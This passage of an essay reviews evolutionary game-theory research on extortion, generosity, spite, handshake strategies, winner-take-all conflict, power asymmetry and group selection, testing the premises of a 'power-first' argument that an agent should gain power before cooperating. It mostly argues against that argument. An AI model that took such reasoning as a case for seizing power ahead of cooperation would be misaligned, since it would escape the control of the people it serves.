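Extortion can still help cooperation get started. In a population of defectors, an extortioner scores 0, the same as the defectors, so extortioners can become common by luck. Unlike defectors, they respond to cooperation, and a cooperator who meets mostly extortioners does better than the extortioners do with each other. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, populations with only always-defect and win-stay, lose-shift defected most of the time. Adding extortioners shifted the balance toward win-stay, lose-shift, and adding tit-for-tat had a similar effect. When the researchers allowed every strategy that remembers one round, extortion did better than chance only in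 populations of up to about 10.

Extortioners can do well in large populations if they belong to one group and their opponents to another, as with buyers and sellers or rulers and subjects, because then extortioners never play one another. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to whatever their hosts did, and the hosts evolved to extort them, ending up with more than 90 percent of the surplus. Evolving slowly helped the hosts because a host that adjusted quickly would have had an incentive to defect against its newly cooperative symbionts, and would then have lost their cooperation.

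This exception matters for the power-first argument. Extortion gives a player control over how the gains are split, but in a single population that control fails because it spreads to everyone. A ruling group whose members exploit only outsiders doesn't have this problem.

### How much generosity selection allows

A player using a generous zero-determinant strategy accepts more than its share of the losses below mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner takes more than its share of the gains above mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measure generosity with a number χ (the inverse of the one Press and Dyson used). For every point a generous player loses, compared with mutual cooperation, its opponent loses χ points. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points a round. If χ is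 0.6 and the generous player averages 1 point, it loses 1 point a round, so its opponent loses 0.6 and averages 1.4.

Such a player scores less than its opponent whenever cooperation breaks down. Against always-defect, it averages −0.22 points and the defector averages 0.67. But if 99 players use this strategy and only one always defects, the 99 average 1.98 points because they play nearly all their matches against each other. The defector still averages 0.67, about a third of their score, even though it beats each of them.

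The result is different with only two players, because then there is nobody else to cooperate with. The same reversal occurs with tit-for-tat. An always-defect player outscores a single tit-for-tat player, but when a second tit-for-tat player joins, the tit-for-tat players average 19.5 points a match while the defector still averages 14.

Stewart and Plotkin proved how generous a player in a population of N can afford to be. They call a strategy robust if no single mutant has more than a neutral mutant's 1/N chance of taking over. When scores have only a weak effect on reproduction, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust against every possible mutant if and only if

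$$\chi \ge \frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

Suppose the resident loses L points when it plays the mutant, so the mutant loses χL. To be safe, the resident must withstand even mutants that cooperate perfectly with each other. Selection, averaged over all the steps from one mutant to N − 1, then holds the mutant back only if (2N − 1)χL ≥ (N + 1)L, which gives the threshold χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

| Population size | Smallest χ allowed | Points a resident can lose for each point the mutant loses |
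|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1.97 |

In a very large population, the resident strategy can lose almost twice as much as the mutant and still be robust. In a population of three, it can lose only a quarter more than the mutant. In a population of two, no generous strategy is robust, because the resident can't lose any more than the mutant.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, again with b = 3 and c = 1, to test whether evolution would lead to these strategies. The populations started out extortionate and could change only to other zero-determinant strategies, and on average they moved steadily toward generosity. In a second set of simulations, the researchers varied the population size and let mutants use any strategy that remembers one round. Except in very small populations, players spent more than 100 times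 longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict. But those strategies are a tiny fraction of the total, so a population could still spend most of its time elsewhere.

### Few rivals and spite

Selection in small populations can favor a player who gives up points to make others lose more. The biologist William Hamilton argued in 1970 that selection could favor such spite. If a player gives up c points to make one of its N − 1 rivals lose h points, the rivals' average falls by h/(N − 1), and the player does better relative to that average only if h/(N − 1) is more than c. With three players, the rival has to lose more than twice as many points as the player gives up. With 101 players, the rival has to lose more than 100 times as many, so spite is hardly ever worthwhile.

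Companies can be in the same position. Many economists have argued that selection leaves only the firms that maximize profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this argument can fail if firms have market power, meaning a single firm's decisions affect the market price. A firm can then give up some profit in a way that hurts its competitors more than itself, which makes it more likely to survive than they are.

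Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units sold. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4 and each makes a profit of 16, and neither can make more by changing its own output. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price drops to 2. Its profit falls to 12, but its rival's falls to 8. When the rival does the same, the price reaches zero and neither firm makes anything. (Their customers do very well.)

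Adding rivals doesn't remove the temptation here, because a lower price hurts all of them at once. With eleven such firms selling one unit each, every firm makes a profit of 1. A firm that sells 1.5 units instead makes only 0.75, but the other ten make 0.5 each. The temptation depends on what share of its competitors a single player can harm, which the number of competitors indicates only roughly.

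The outcome also depends on how scores determine who reproduces. In most of these models, an individual reproduces, or gets imitated, according to its average score against everyone. If the winner of each match replaced the loser instead, always-defect would gain a member every time it met tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat would die out from any starting share below 100 percent, however many points its players earned from each other. A war of conquest looks more like this second rule. Peaceful tribes can grow rich by trading, but if they fight the conqueror one at a time, each must be strong enough to avoid losing its own war. Their wealth helps only if they can turn it into defense in time.

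Premise 2 is therefore weakest where there are many players and none can do much harm to the rest. It is much stronger among a few great powers or dominant firms, and in any contest the loser doesn't survive.

### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak divide many of the best-known strategies into two classes, rivals and partners. A rival, such as always-defect or an extortioner, never scores less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. A partner gets the full payoff for mutual cooperation when it meets its own kind. No opponent can get more than that payoff against a partner, and if an opponent gets exactly that payoff, the partner does too. An opponent can still outscore a partner, but only by accepting less than mutual cooperation would have given it.

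Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after every cooperation and forgives some defections. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an endless game, this strategy is a partner if it forgives fewer than one defection in three. Always-cooperate is too lenient to be a partner, since a defector gets 5 points a round from it. An agent that seeks mutual cooperation therefore has to be able to retaliate, but it doesn't have to outscore its opponent.

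If the game has a finite expected length, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner must never defect first, and a rival must never cooperate first, because its opponent might defect in that round and keep the lead. Tit-for-tat is both only when the game goes on forever and the first round has no weight. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched exhaustively for other strategies that are both and found some. One of them, CAPRI, did well in evolutionary simulations under a broad range of conditions. A cooperative agent may therefore be able to avoid ever falling behind its opponent, at least when relationships last long enough.

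Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak found in simulations that partners did well when the population was large, mistakes were rare and cooperation brought large benefits. Rivals did well in small populations and in short games. The researchers connect this with laboratory evidence that people cooperate less when they pay attention to what the other players earn.

Neither class can dominate a population permanently. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators score as well as everyone else and may become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. In a population of defectors, a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round scores as well as the defectors do and can allow more cooperative strategies to spread. If players never make mistakes, some rare alternative can displace any strategy in the repeated game, so no strategy is evolutionarily stable. Cooperation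 comes and goes, and the conditions affect how long each period lasts.

### Taking over and holding on

A strategy that spreads well when rare may be poor at keeping others out once it is common. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities for every pair of 164 strategies. They ran the Moran process 1,000 times for each pair and starting mixture, with populations of 2 to 14 and matches of 200 rounds.

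In populations of two, always-defect had the second-best average chance of taking over, and an extortionate strategy came 16th. Neither was among the best in larger populations. In populations of 14, the best invader was a program trained to score as many points as possible in tournaments. A single copy took over 21 percent of the time on average, compared with 7 percent for a neutral mutant. The strong invaders generally didn't defect first, but they retaliated when others did.

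The strategies that best resisted invasion used a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets players of the same type recognize each other. One such strategy, called Collective Strategy, cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If its opponent does the same, it then cooperates for as long as the opponent does. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the match. In a population of 14, it defeated a lone invader 99.8 percent of the time, compared with the 93 percent expected if neither strategy had an advantage. Two of the strategies that Knight and colleagues trained in the Moran process developed handshakes without being programmed to.

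Two players using Collective Strategy get 598 points each over 200 rounds, only 2 fewer than if they had skipped the handshake and cooperated throughout. The handshake mainly hurts outsiders, including cooperative ones. Tit-for-tat fails the test by cooperating in the second round, and Collective Strategy then defects until the match ends. Selection for resistance can therefore produce players who cooperate almost perfectly with their own kind and defect against everyone else.

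*The Art of War* reports that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies, which include extortion, are generally unstable in evolving populations but can succeed if players can identify their opponents. Extortioners that spare each other avoid the worst result of their success, which is having to play against their own strategy. For a cooperation-seeking agent, recognizing other cooperators, including unfamiliar ones, is therefore about as important as deciding to cooperate.

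### When the payoffs can change

These results all assume that the payoff table stays the same while strategies evolve. Stewart and Plotkin later dropped this assumption, as Scientific American's *Game Theory Calls Cooperation into Question* reports. Their players passed on both a strategy and a set of payoffs to their offspring, and either could mutate. Mutations that made defection more tempting spread until the population reached a tipping point and defection took over, although Plotkin had expected cooperation to survive.

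Generosity did well in that model while the payoffs stayed fixed, but selection undermined cooperation by changing them. The players didn't choose the new payoffs, and none of them could use its winnings to impose worse terms on another player.

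## When winners gain control over later games

Premise 3 is that winning power now makes later wins more likely. The basic repeated game does not include this effect, because winners and losers face the same payoffs in the next match.

A lead can matter much more when winning one contest improves the odds in the next. Suppose two tribes share ten provinces, and each battle moves one province from the loser to the winner until one tribe has all ten. If every battle is a coin toss, a tribe that leads six to four has a 60 percent chance of taking all ten. If a tribe's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the provinces, the same lead gives it a 75 percent chance. For a lead of seven to three, the chance rises from 70 percent with coin tosses to 91 percent.

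Before the first battle, though, two equal tribes each have an even chance of losing everything, with or without carry-over. Winning early is valuable, but an agent that chooses to fight may lose, so whether it should fight depends on what it could get by settling.

### A long future can favor fighting

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a high probability of further rounds protects cooperation because a defector has more to lose. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) shows that this effect can reverse when today's winner controls the later rounds.

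In the experiment, two players competed for 100 points a round. If both chose to split, each got 50 points and paid 30 to stay armed, which left 20. (The instructions used neutral words and called this payment a "standard fee.") If either player chose to fight, a coin toss decided the winner and the fight destroyed 30 points. Both players still paid for arms, so the winner came out 40 points ahead and the loser 30 behind. From then on, the winner got all 100 points each round without paying for arms, and the loser got nothing.

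A fight is therefore worth 5 points on average in the first round and 50 in each later round, while splitting is worth 20 in every round.

| Continuation probability | Average total from splitting | Average total from fighting | Choices to fight | Matches settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Fighting pays better once the continuation probability is above one third, which happens to be the threshold above which tit-for-tat can resist defectors in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A high chance of future rounds can therefore sustain cooperation in the donation game but destroy it when winners gain control over later games.

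The 72 participants mostly behaved as the theory predicts, although they still chose to fight about a quarter of the time when fighting lowered the average score. Peaceful matches were rarer than peaceful choices because a single player could start a fight, as in Schmookler's parable.

The advantage of fighting comes from avoiding the 30 points a round that each player loses in an armed peace. Control over later games does not itself raise a player's expected score, because an even chance of 100 points a round or nothing is worth 50 on average, the same as an equal split without arms. If each player lost only 5 points by staying armed, fighting would be better only above a continuation probability of 3/4, and if they lost none, it would never be better.

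McBride and Skaperdas therefore require two conditions. Fighting must change the rivals' later positions in a way that settling does not, and the rivals must be unable to make enforceable long-term agreements about arms. Premise 3 causes harm here only if premise 6, that nobody enforces rules, also holds. The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, where a company may refuse a cheap settlement because a court victory would discourage later challengers.

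When players can choose how much to spend on arms, a longer future also makes them spend more to keep the peace. In an extension of the model, raising the continuation probability from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles what each side spends. In an earlier model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos, *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996), waste likewise increases when agents care more about the future, when resources can grow faster, or when conflict is more effective. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, cites the observation that the more a declining state values the future, the stronger its incentive to go to war now.

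Fighting is still a risky way to survive. An agent that fights three rivals in turn at even odds, with the loser eliminated each time, has a one-in-eight chance of surviving, so the high average comes from a few winners. In the two-player game, a cooperation-seeking agent that wins has eliminated its only partner.

### Why the stronger partner stops cooperating

Most winners gain only partial control, so the weaker side still has something to offer. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, using a donation game between unequal partners. Each player who cooperates gives up c, but a strong player's cooperation gives the other (1+α)b, while a weak player's gives only (1−α)b. Here α measures how unequal the players are, from 0 for equals to nearly 1. Two cooperators always produce a total benefit of 2b,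 so inequality changes only how that benefit is divided.

Suppose both play tit-for-tat and the continuation probability is w, so a match lasts 1/(1−w) rounds on average. The strong player gains (1−α)b − c in each round. If it defected throughout, it would get (1−α)b in the first round and nothing afterward, because its partner would stop cooperating. Reciprocating is better for the strong player if

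$$\frac{(1-\alpha)b-c}{1-w} > (1-\alpha)b, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \frac{c}{(1-\alpha)b}$$

The weak player's condition is the same with (1+α) in place of (1−α), which is easier to meet. With b = 3 and c = 1, the strong player's condition works out as follows:

| α | Strong player gives | Weak player gives | Strong player's gain per round of mutual cooperation | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
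| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | no value is enough |

At α = 0.5, the weak player gains 3.5 points a round and would keep reciprocating at any w above 2/9, but the strong player has little reason to continue because its partner can do so little for it. Once α reaches 2/3, the strong player gives up at least as much as it receives each round, so it gains nothing from reciprocating, however long the relationship lasts.

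Reciprocity also becomes harder to start. When w is 0.9 and the partners are equal, a player scores more by reciprocating than by defecting if at least 6 percent of its potential partners reciprocate. At α = 0.5, a strong player needs 22 percent of the weak players to reciprocate.

In this model, a strong player has more control over its partner's score but earns less from mutual cooperation than the partner does. No player becomes strong by winning, so the model can't show that power compounds. It does show the incentives players face once power is unequal, and these pose a problem for a power-first policy. An agent that planned to cooperate after gaining control would then earn fewer points from cooperation than before. If it cooperated anyway because it valued cooperation in itself, a less principled rival in the same position could outscore it.

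### Treating the weak differently

People's power often depends on the situation, so Colnaghi and colleagues also let each player be strong in some meetings and weak in others. Each strategy used either tit-for-tat or always-defect against each type of partner (equal, stronger or weaker), so there were eight possible strategies.

In the prisoner's dilemma, treating partners differently based on their strength hardly ever helped. Selection favored defecting against everyone when relationships were short and reciprocating with everyone when they were long. A strategy that reciprocated only with equals did best in a narrow range of relationship lengths in between, and only in large populations. Strategies that treat the strong and the weak differently do badly against copies of themselves, because one partner defects while the other tries to cooperate.

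The result was different in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and both can go home if at least one shovels. Each would rather leave the work to the other, but shoveling alone is better than staying stuck, at least when the two are equal. In this game, a strategy can do well by cooperating with equals and stronger partners and defecting against weaker ones.

For example, let each driver's usual benefit from getting home be 1, and let shoveling subtract a total of 0.8 from their payoffs. At α = 0.5, getting home is worth 1.5 to the weak driver and 0.5 to the strong one. If they split the work equally, the strong driver gains only 0.1. If the weak driver shovels alone, the strong driver gains 0.5 and the weak one still gains 0.7. Since everyone is sometimes strong and sometimes weak, a player who does all the work today can expect someone else to do it later.

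This strategy did best when the continuation probability (w) was low or moderate. A weak tit-for-tat player shovels alone only once and then refuses, so exploiting it yields a single gain of 0.5. Sharing the work yields 0.1 in every round, which adds up to more if w is above 0.8. In both games, cooperation declined as power became more unequal. The opportunistic strategy's success also depended on players switching between strong and weak positions, because a permanently weak player never gets to benefit from the other player doing all the work.

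### Rich and poor partners

Unequal wealth produces a similar problem. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) considers players who receive a fixed income every round and choose how much of it to put into a common fund. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the result equally among the players. If there are two players and both have a productivity of 1.6, every point contributed gives 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other gains 0.8.

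A player will keep contributing only if the partner's future contributions are worth more than what it would save by stopping now. Even if the partner punishes the first defection by never contributing again, these two players will both keep contributing only if, for each, 0.8 times the continuation probability times the partner's income is at least 0.2 times the player's own income. When the continuation probability is 0.9, the richer player's income can be at most 3.6 times the poorer one's. Above that ratio, the poorer player has too little to withhold to keep the richer one contributing. Hauser and colleagues prove that in any game of this general kind, full cooperation fails if one player has too large a share of the income.

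Some inequality can help, however, if the players also differ in productivity. Their general condition gives these thresholds for the five combinations they tested on people:

| Incomes | Productivities | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 for the richer, 1.3 for the poorer | 0.23 |
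| 75 and 25 | 1.3 for the richer, 1.9 for the poorer | no value is enough |

A productive player loses little by contributing, so it can have a larger income and still want to take part. Among the 203 pairs that completed the online experiment, those in which the more productive player was also richer produced the most. When the less productive player was richer, cooperation broke down. In 12 percent of rounds in that group, the poorer player contributed all 25 of its tokens and the richer player also contributed 25, out of 75.

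Another experiment, *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, found that starting inequality increased cooperation among people in changing networks. This is some evidence that inequality isn't harmful everywhere, particularly where people aren't tied to one partner.

These incomes never change, so a player can't raise its later income by exploiting its partner. If winnings added to income, a successful defector might become so rich that its partners could no longer discipline it. But a productive cooperator could get richer too, and the table suggests that this would, up to a point, make cooperation easier to sustain.

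### Giving power to the cooperators

*Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (Majeski, 2004) simulates states that accumulate their winnings. Sixty states start on a grid of 400 squares and play repeated games with any neighbors. Each state adds its scores to its store of energy and uses energy to survive, at a rate that rises as the grid fills. A state dies of old age or when its energy falls below zero. At 1,000 units of energy, a state splits into two with 500 each, and the copy sometimes has a slightly different strategy.

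To test the effect of power, Majeski put ten cooperative states among fifty that always defected, and gave power only to the cooperators. In some runs, the cooperators got higher payoffs from every outcome. In others, they could refuse to deal with a neighbor that had defected in three of their last six meetings, if they had more energy than it did. This right to refuse comes close to what premise 3 describes, because past winnings give a state some control over the terms of later games.

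Power helped unconditional cooperators displace defectors. Across the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt (in which both players like mutual cooperation best but fear cooperating alone), they did so in 68 percent of runs with power and 20 percent without it. They succeeded in 87 percent of runs when power gave them the right to refuse, compared with 50 percent when it gave them higher payoffs. Refusal spared cooperators long losing streaks and left defectors to harm one another.

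In the prisoner's dilemma alone, unconditional cooperators never succeeded without power. They succeeded in seven of ten runs when they had the right to refuse, but cooperation later collapsed at least once in five of those seven. Ten tit-for-tat states drove out the defectors in all five runs without any special power. So did ten states that cooperated until a partner first defected and then never cooperated with it again.

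This only weakly supports the idea that cooperators need power. An agent too trusting to retaliate benefited from being able to walk away, but a reciprocator in the same world did well without that ability. The successful cooperators all cooperated from the first move and grew rich as a result, rather than building up strength first. This counts against premise 4, that gaining power requires giving up some cooperation. But Majeski's defectors never received the right to refuse or the higher payoffs, so these runs did not test what happens when exploiters gain power.

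Unequal power spreads cooperation in Majeski's model but undermines it in the two studies of unequal partners. In all three, cooperation lasts when an exploited partner can withhold something the exploiter needs. A weak partner in the model of Colnaghi and colleagues has too little to withhold, as does a poor one in that of Hauser and colleagues. The right to refuse lets Majeski's cooperators withhold their help, even though their strategy never retaliates.

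### Accumulated wealth and death

Wealth can also protect cooperators that have no memory. *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Epstein, 1998) describes a simulation in which agents wander a grid of 900 squares, and each agent either always cooperates or always defects. They can't recognize each other or remember past meetings. When two cooperators meet, each gains 5 points, and when two defectors meet, each loses 5. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 6 and the cooperator loses 6. Agents die if their wealth falls below zero, and those with more than 10 points have a child if there is room nearby.

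After 500 steps, thirty runs averaged 779 cooperators and 121 defectors. Neighboring cooperators increased each other's wealth and filled the squares around them with their children, while groups of defectors ran out of wealth. A cooperator surrounded by many others could save enough to survive many later encounters with defectors. Cooperation persisted even when Epstein limited lifespans and gave half of all children the opposite of their parent's strategy.

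Cooperation did not persist when agents met at random across the whole population. It also failed when Epstein added 6 points to every payoff, because defectors could then survive by playing one another, although cooperators took over under a different set of positive payoffs and very short lives. Accumulation thus favored cooperators mainly when they lived near each other and defection was ruinous. Rich agents played by the same payoff table as poor ones, so their wealth protected them and let them have children but gave them no more control over others.

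An informal simulation posted on a discussion forum comes closer to the power-first argument, because a player's points are its power. Points affect the payoffs, so a meeting between unequal players has different results from one between equals, and a player who reaches zero dies. One strategy, Opportunist, defects against anyone weaker and plays tit-for-tat with everyone else. Another, Avenger, cooperates until its partner defects and then never forgives. It also retaliates against players who attacked someone else first.

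When Avengers were present, the strategies that never attacked first won if the game lasted long enough. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes won. A milder strategy, which opened with one defection against known aggressors and then played tit-for-tat, did not reliably prevent this.

The standard version had 150 players, 60 of them "nice", meaning they never attacked an innocent player first. By round 200, about 15 of the nice players (25 percent) were still alive, compared with under 1 percent of the other 90. In a version with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers and no Opportunists survived.

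Players in this simulation can use power to gain more power and to kill other players, yet the exploiters still did worse than the nice players. One reason is that players an Opportunist hasn't attacked also become its enemies. The results were similar when players formed alliances instead of relying on a public label for aggressors. When half of first attacks could lead others to mistake the victim for the attacker, Opportunists won slightly more often, but the nice players still usually won.

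The simulation is weak evidence about anything outside it. Its author chose the payoffs and the starting mix of players, and conceded that the results may not apply to the real world. Nice players made up 40 percent of the population at the start and did better when there were more of them, so a few Avengers among many Opportunists might do badly. Three quarters of the nice players also died, so a cooperative strategy can win even when most of the individuals who follow it die.

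Opportunist also differs from the power-first policy. It exploits others when it is strong, whereas a power-first agent intends to cooperate once it is strong. But if that agent attacked innocent players while gaining power, Avengers would treat it as an aggressor regardless of its later plans. Withholding cooperation without attacking anyone might be safer, but a game with only two moves doesn't allow that.

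### When the payoffs themselves evolve

Control over later games includes control over the payoffs from cooperation. In the model of changing payoffs mentioned earlier, cooperation undermined itself without any player taking control. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) started with populations of 100 playing the donation game, with a benefit b = 3 and a cost c = 1. Mutations that raised the benefit always raised the cost too. In the main example, b rose by 1.25 points for each point added to c.

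While nearly everyone cooperates, mutations that raise both the benefit and the cost of cooperation spread because players with them earn more. These mutations make mutual cooperation more rewarding but also easier to exploit. For example, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round against a constant defector, which gives the defector an average of b/2 points a round.

| Cost c | Benefit b | Each player's score when both cooperate | Defector's score against win-stay, lose-shift |
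|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

At the original payoffs, a lone defector scores less than the win-stay, lose-shift players around it. When the cost has risen to 3, it scores more than they do, even though mutual cooperation yields more than it did at the start. The ratio of benefit to cost, which determines how many cooperative strategies can resist invasion, has fallen from 3 to 1.83. As defectors took over in the simulations, average scores often fell, although the rewards for cooperation kept rising. Alexander Stewart explains in *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), a University of Pennsylvania press release, that cooperators create the conditions for their own collapse.

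Something similar may happen among marine bacteria that release iron-collecting molecules their neighbors can also use. One mutation might change how much a bacterium releases, and another might let it absorb more iron by using more energy. Defectors are common in these populations, as the model predicts, though there could be other explanations.

The collapse of cooperation depends on how payoffs can change. When Stewart and Plotkin let benefits grow without raising costs, cooperation remained stable. When costs rose faster than benefits, selection reduced both and cooperation became more common, although its payoff fell. They also let a player who cooperated with a defector recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation still collapsed at first, but then the prisoner's dilemma turned into a snowdrift game and most players took turns cooperating.

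In other versions, a player's mutations changed its opponent's payoffs, which gave the player limited power over the terms of the game. Cooperation still collapsed when players could set their opponents' costs, but it spread when they could set their opponents' benefits, even though each act of cooperation was worth less.

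## Cooperation inside groups and competition between them

According to Premise 4, agents must cooperate less to gain power. Majeski's cooperators were an exception because they grew rich by cooperating from the first move. A more general objection is that cooperation itself produces power. A group whose members help one another may have more children, make better tools and win more wars than a group whose members cheat each other. Selection between groups could then favor cooperators even if selection inside every group favors defectors.

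### Losing in each group and gaining overall

Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. People play the donation game (b = 3, c = 1, with one point added to every score) only within their own group, and each person leaves as many offspring as their average score. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person also counts as one of their own partners.

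| | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 192 | 68 | from 80% to 74% |
| Group 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 12 | 128 | from 20% to 9% |
| Whole population | 2.04 | 1.96 | 204 | 196 | from 50% to 51% |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups, yet they gain overall, because the more cooperative group has 260 offspring and the other only 140.

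George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on animal conflict, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives its general form in a few lines. The average of any trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change from parent to offspring. If we treat whole groups as the parents, the equation becomes

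$$\Delta p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_j, p_j)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w_j\,\Delta p_j]}{\bar{w}}$$

Here p is the cooperators' share of the whole population, p_j is their share of group j, w_j is that group's average fitness and w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The first term is selection between groups and the second is selection within them. In the example, the covariance is 0.18 and w̄ is 2, so selection between groups adds 9 percentage points to the cooperators' share, while selection within groups subtracts 8.

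The groups have to differ a lot for this to work. Geneticists measure the difference by F_ST, the fraction of all variation that lies between groups. Cooperation increases in this game only if F_ST is greater than c/b, which is one third, and here F_ST is 0.36.

The gain also doesn't last if the two groups keep growing. Over the next three generations, the cooperators' share goes to 53, 51 and then 43 percent. By then nearly everyone descends from the first group, and defectors are a majority there too. For the gain to last, something has to keep making the groups different.

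### Many small groups or a few large ones

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak proposed one such process in 2006. In their model, members of a group reproduce according to their scores, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches n members, it occasionally splits in two and another group dies out, so the number of groups stays at m. Otherwise a random member dies to make room. If splits are rare, scores affect reproduction only weakly, and n and m are both large, selection favors cooperators when

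$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m}$$

Because splits are rare, a cooperator's descendants normally take over their own group or disappear from it before it divides. Taking over requires about n steps, and cooperators have a disadvantage of c at each one. Their group must then replace the other groups, which requires about m steps, with an advantage of b − c at each one. Cooperators do better than chance if m(b − c) is greater than nc, and dividing by mc gives the formula.

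| Largest group size (n) | Number of groups (m) | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 2 | about 51 |

When b is 3 and c is 1, the number of groups must be more than half the number of members in each group. Bands of foragers might meet this condition, but a few great powers with millions of citizens fall far short of it. Large groups can still stay cooperative if they police their members, but the displacement of other groups by cooperative ones would not by itself keep defectors from spreading.

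The psychologist Donald Campbell had a different reason to doubt that selection improves modern nations. In *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution* (1975), he thought that customs and moral rules had improved over centuries because societies conquered, converted and imitated one another. This process requires fairly steady conditions, so that what worked for one society keeps working for others. But there are now so few major nations, and they affect each other so much, that a change in one may change the conditions for all of them. He thought the result could be a runaway process instead of gradual adaptation.

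### Altruists who fight outsiders

Neither argument so far explains why groups would fight. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) presents a model in which war itself evolves. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Only people who are both altruistic and parochial will fight, because a selfish person won't risk death for the group.

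Selection within groups works against people who are altruistic, parochial or both, because each trait lowers their own payoffs. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. In a peaceful meeting with another group, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each of its tolerant members, up to 0.026, while a parochial person gains nothing.

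In each generation every group meets another. The more parochial people there are on either side, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile, but a hostile meeting can lead to war only if one group has a larger share of fighters than the other. Suppose fighters make up 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. A hostile meeting then has a 20 percent chance of leading to war, which is the difference between the two shares. If war comes, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. The stronger side wins 60 percent of the time, and otherwise the war is a draw. After a win, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children settle the land the dead leave behind.

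The simulations had 20 groups, and a quarter of the people moved to a random group each generation. Everyone began tolerant and selfish, according to *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the researchers' description of their program. Over very long runs, the population spent most of its time in one of two conditions.

| | Peaceful condition | Warlike condition |
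|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruists | 4% | about two thirds |
| Hostile meetings between groups | 24% | about three quarters |

In the warlike condition, war killed 3.6 percent of the population each generation, less than a third of the rate Choi and Bowles considered realistic for early humans. A population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War was most common when fighters made up 40 to 70 percent of the population. When their share was higher, groups were more evenly matched and fought less, a little like Schmookler's tribes after all of them have armed.

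Altruism and hostility succeeded only together. Hostility caused wars, and the groups with more altruists usually won them. This counts against premise 4, since the groups that gained land were those whose members made sacrifices for each other. But a cooperation-seeking agent would probably be a tolerant altruist, and tolerant altruists were rare in both conditions. Tolerant people traded with neighboring groups but contributed little to their own, and the altruists killed members of neighboring groups.

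Choi and Bowles point out that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. They showed only that such a predisposition could have evolved alongside war. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists less common by making groups more alike.

### How much war altruism needs

Samuel Bowles then asked whether prehistoric people fought enough for this to matter. For *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), he collected evidence from 15 archaeological studies and 8 studies of more recent hunter-gatherers. War caused 14 percent of deaths on average, ranging from none at a site in Niger to 46 percent at one in Nubia.

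He put these numbers into a simpler model. In each generation a group fights a decisive war with probability k. The loser disappears, and the winner divides in two and takes its place. The greatest cost that altruism can impose on an individual and still spread is

$$c^* = 2k\lambda_A\left(\frac{F_{ST}}{1-F_{ST}} + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

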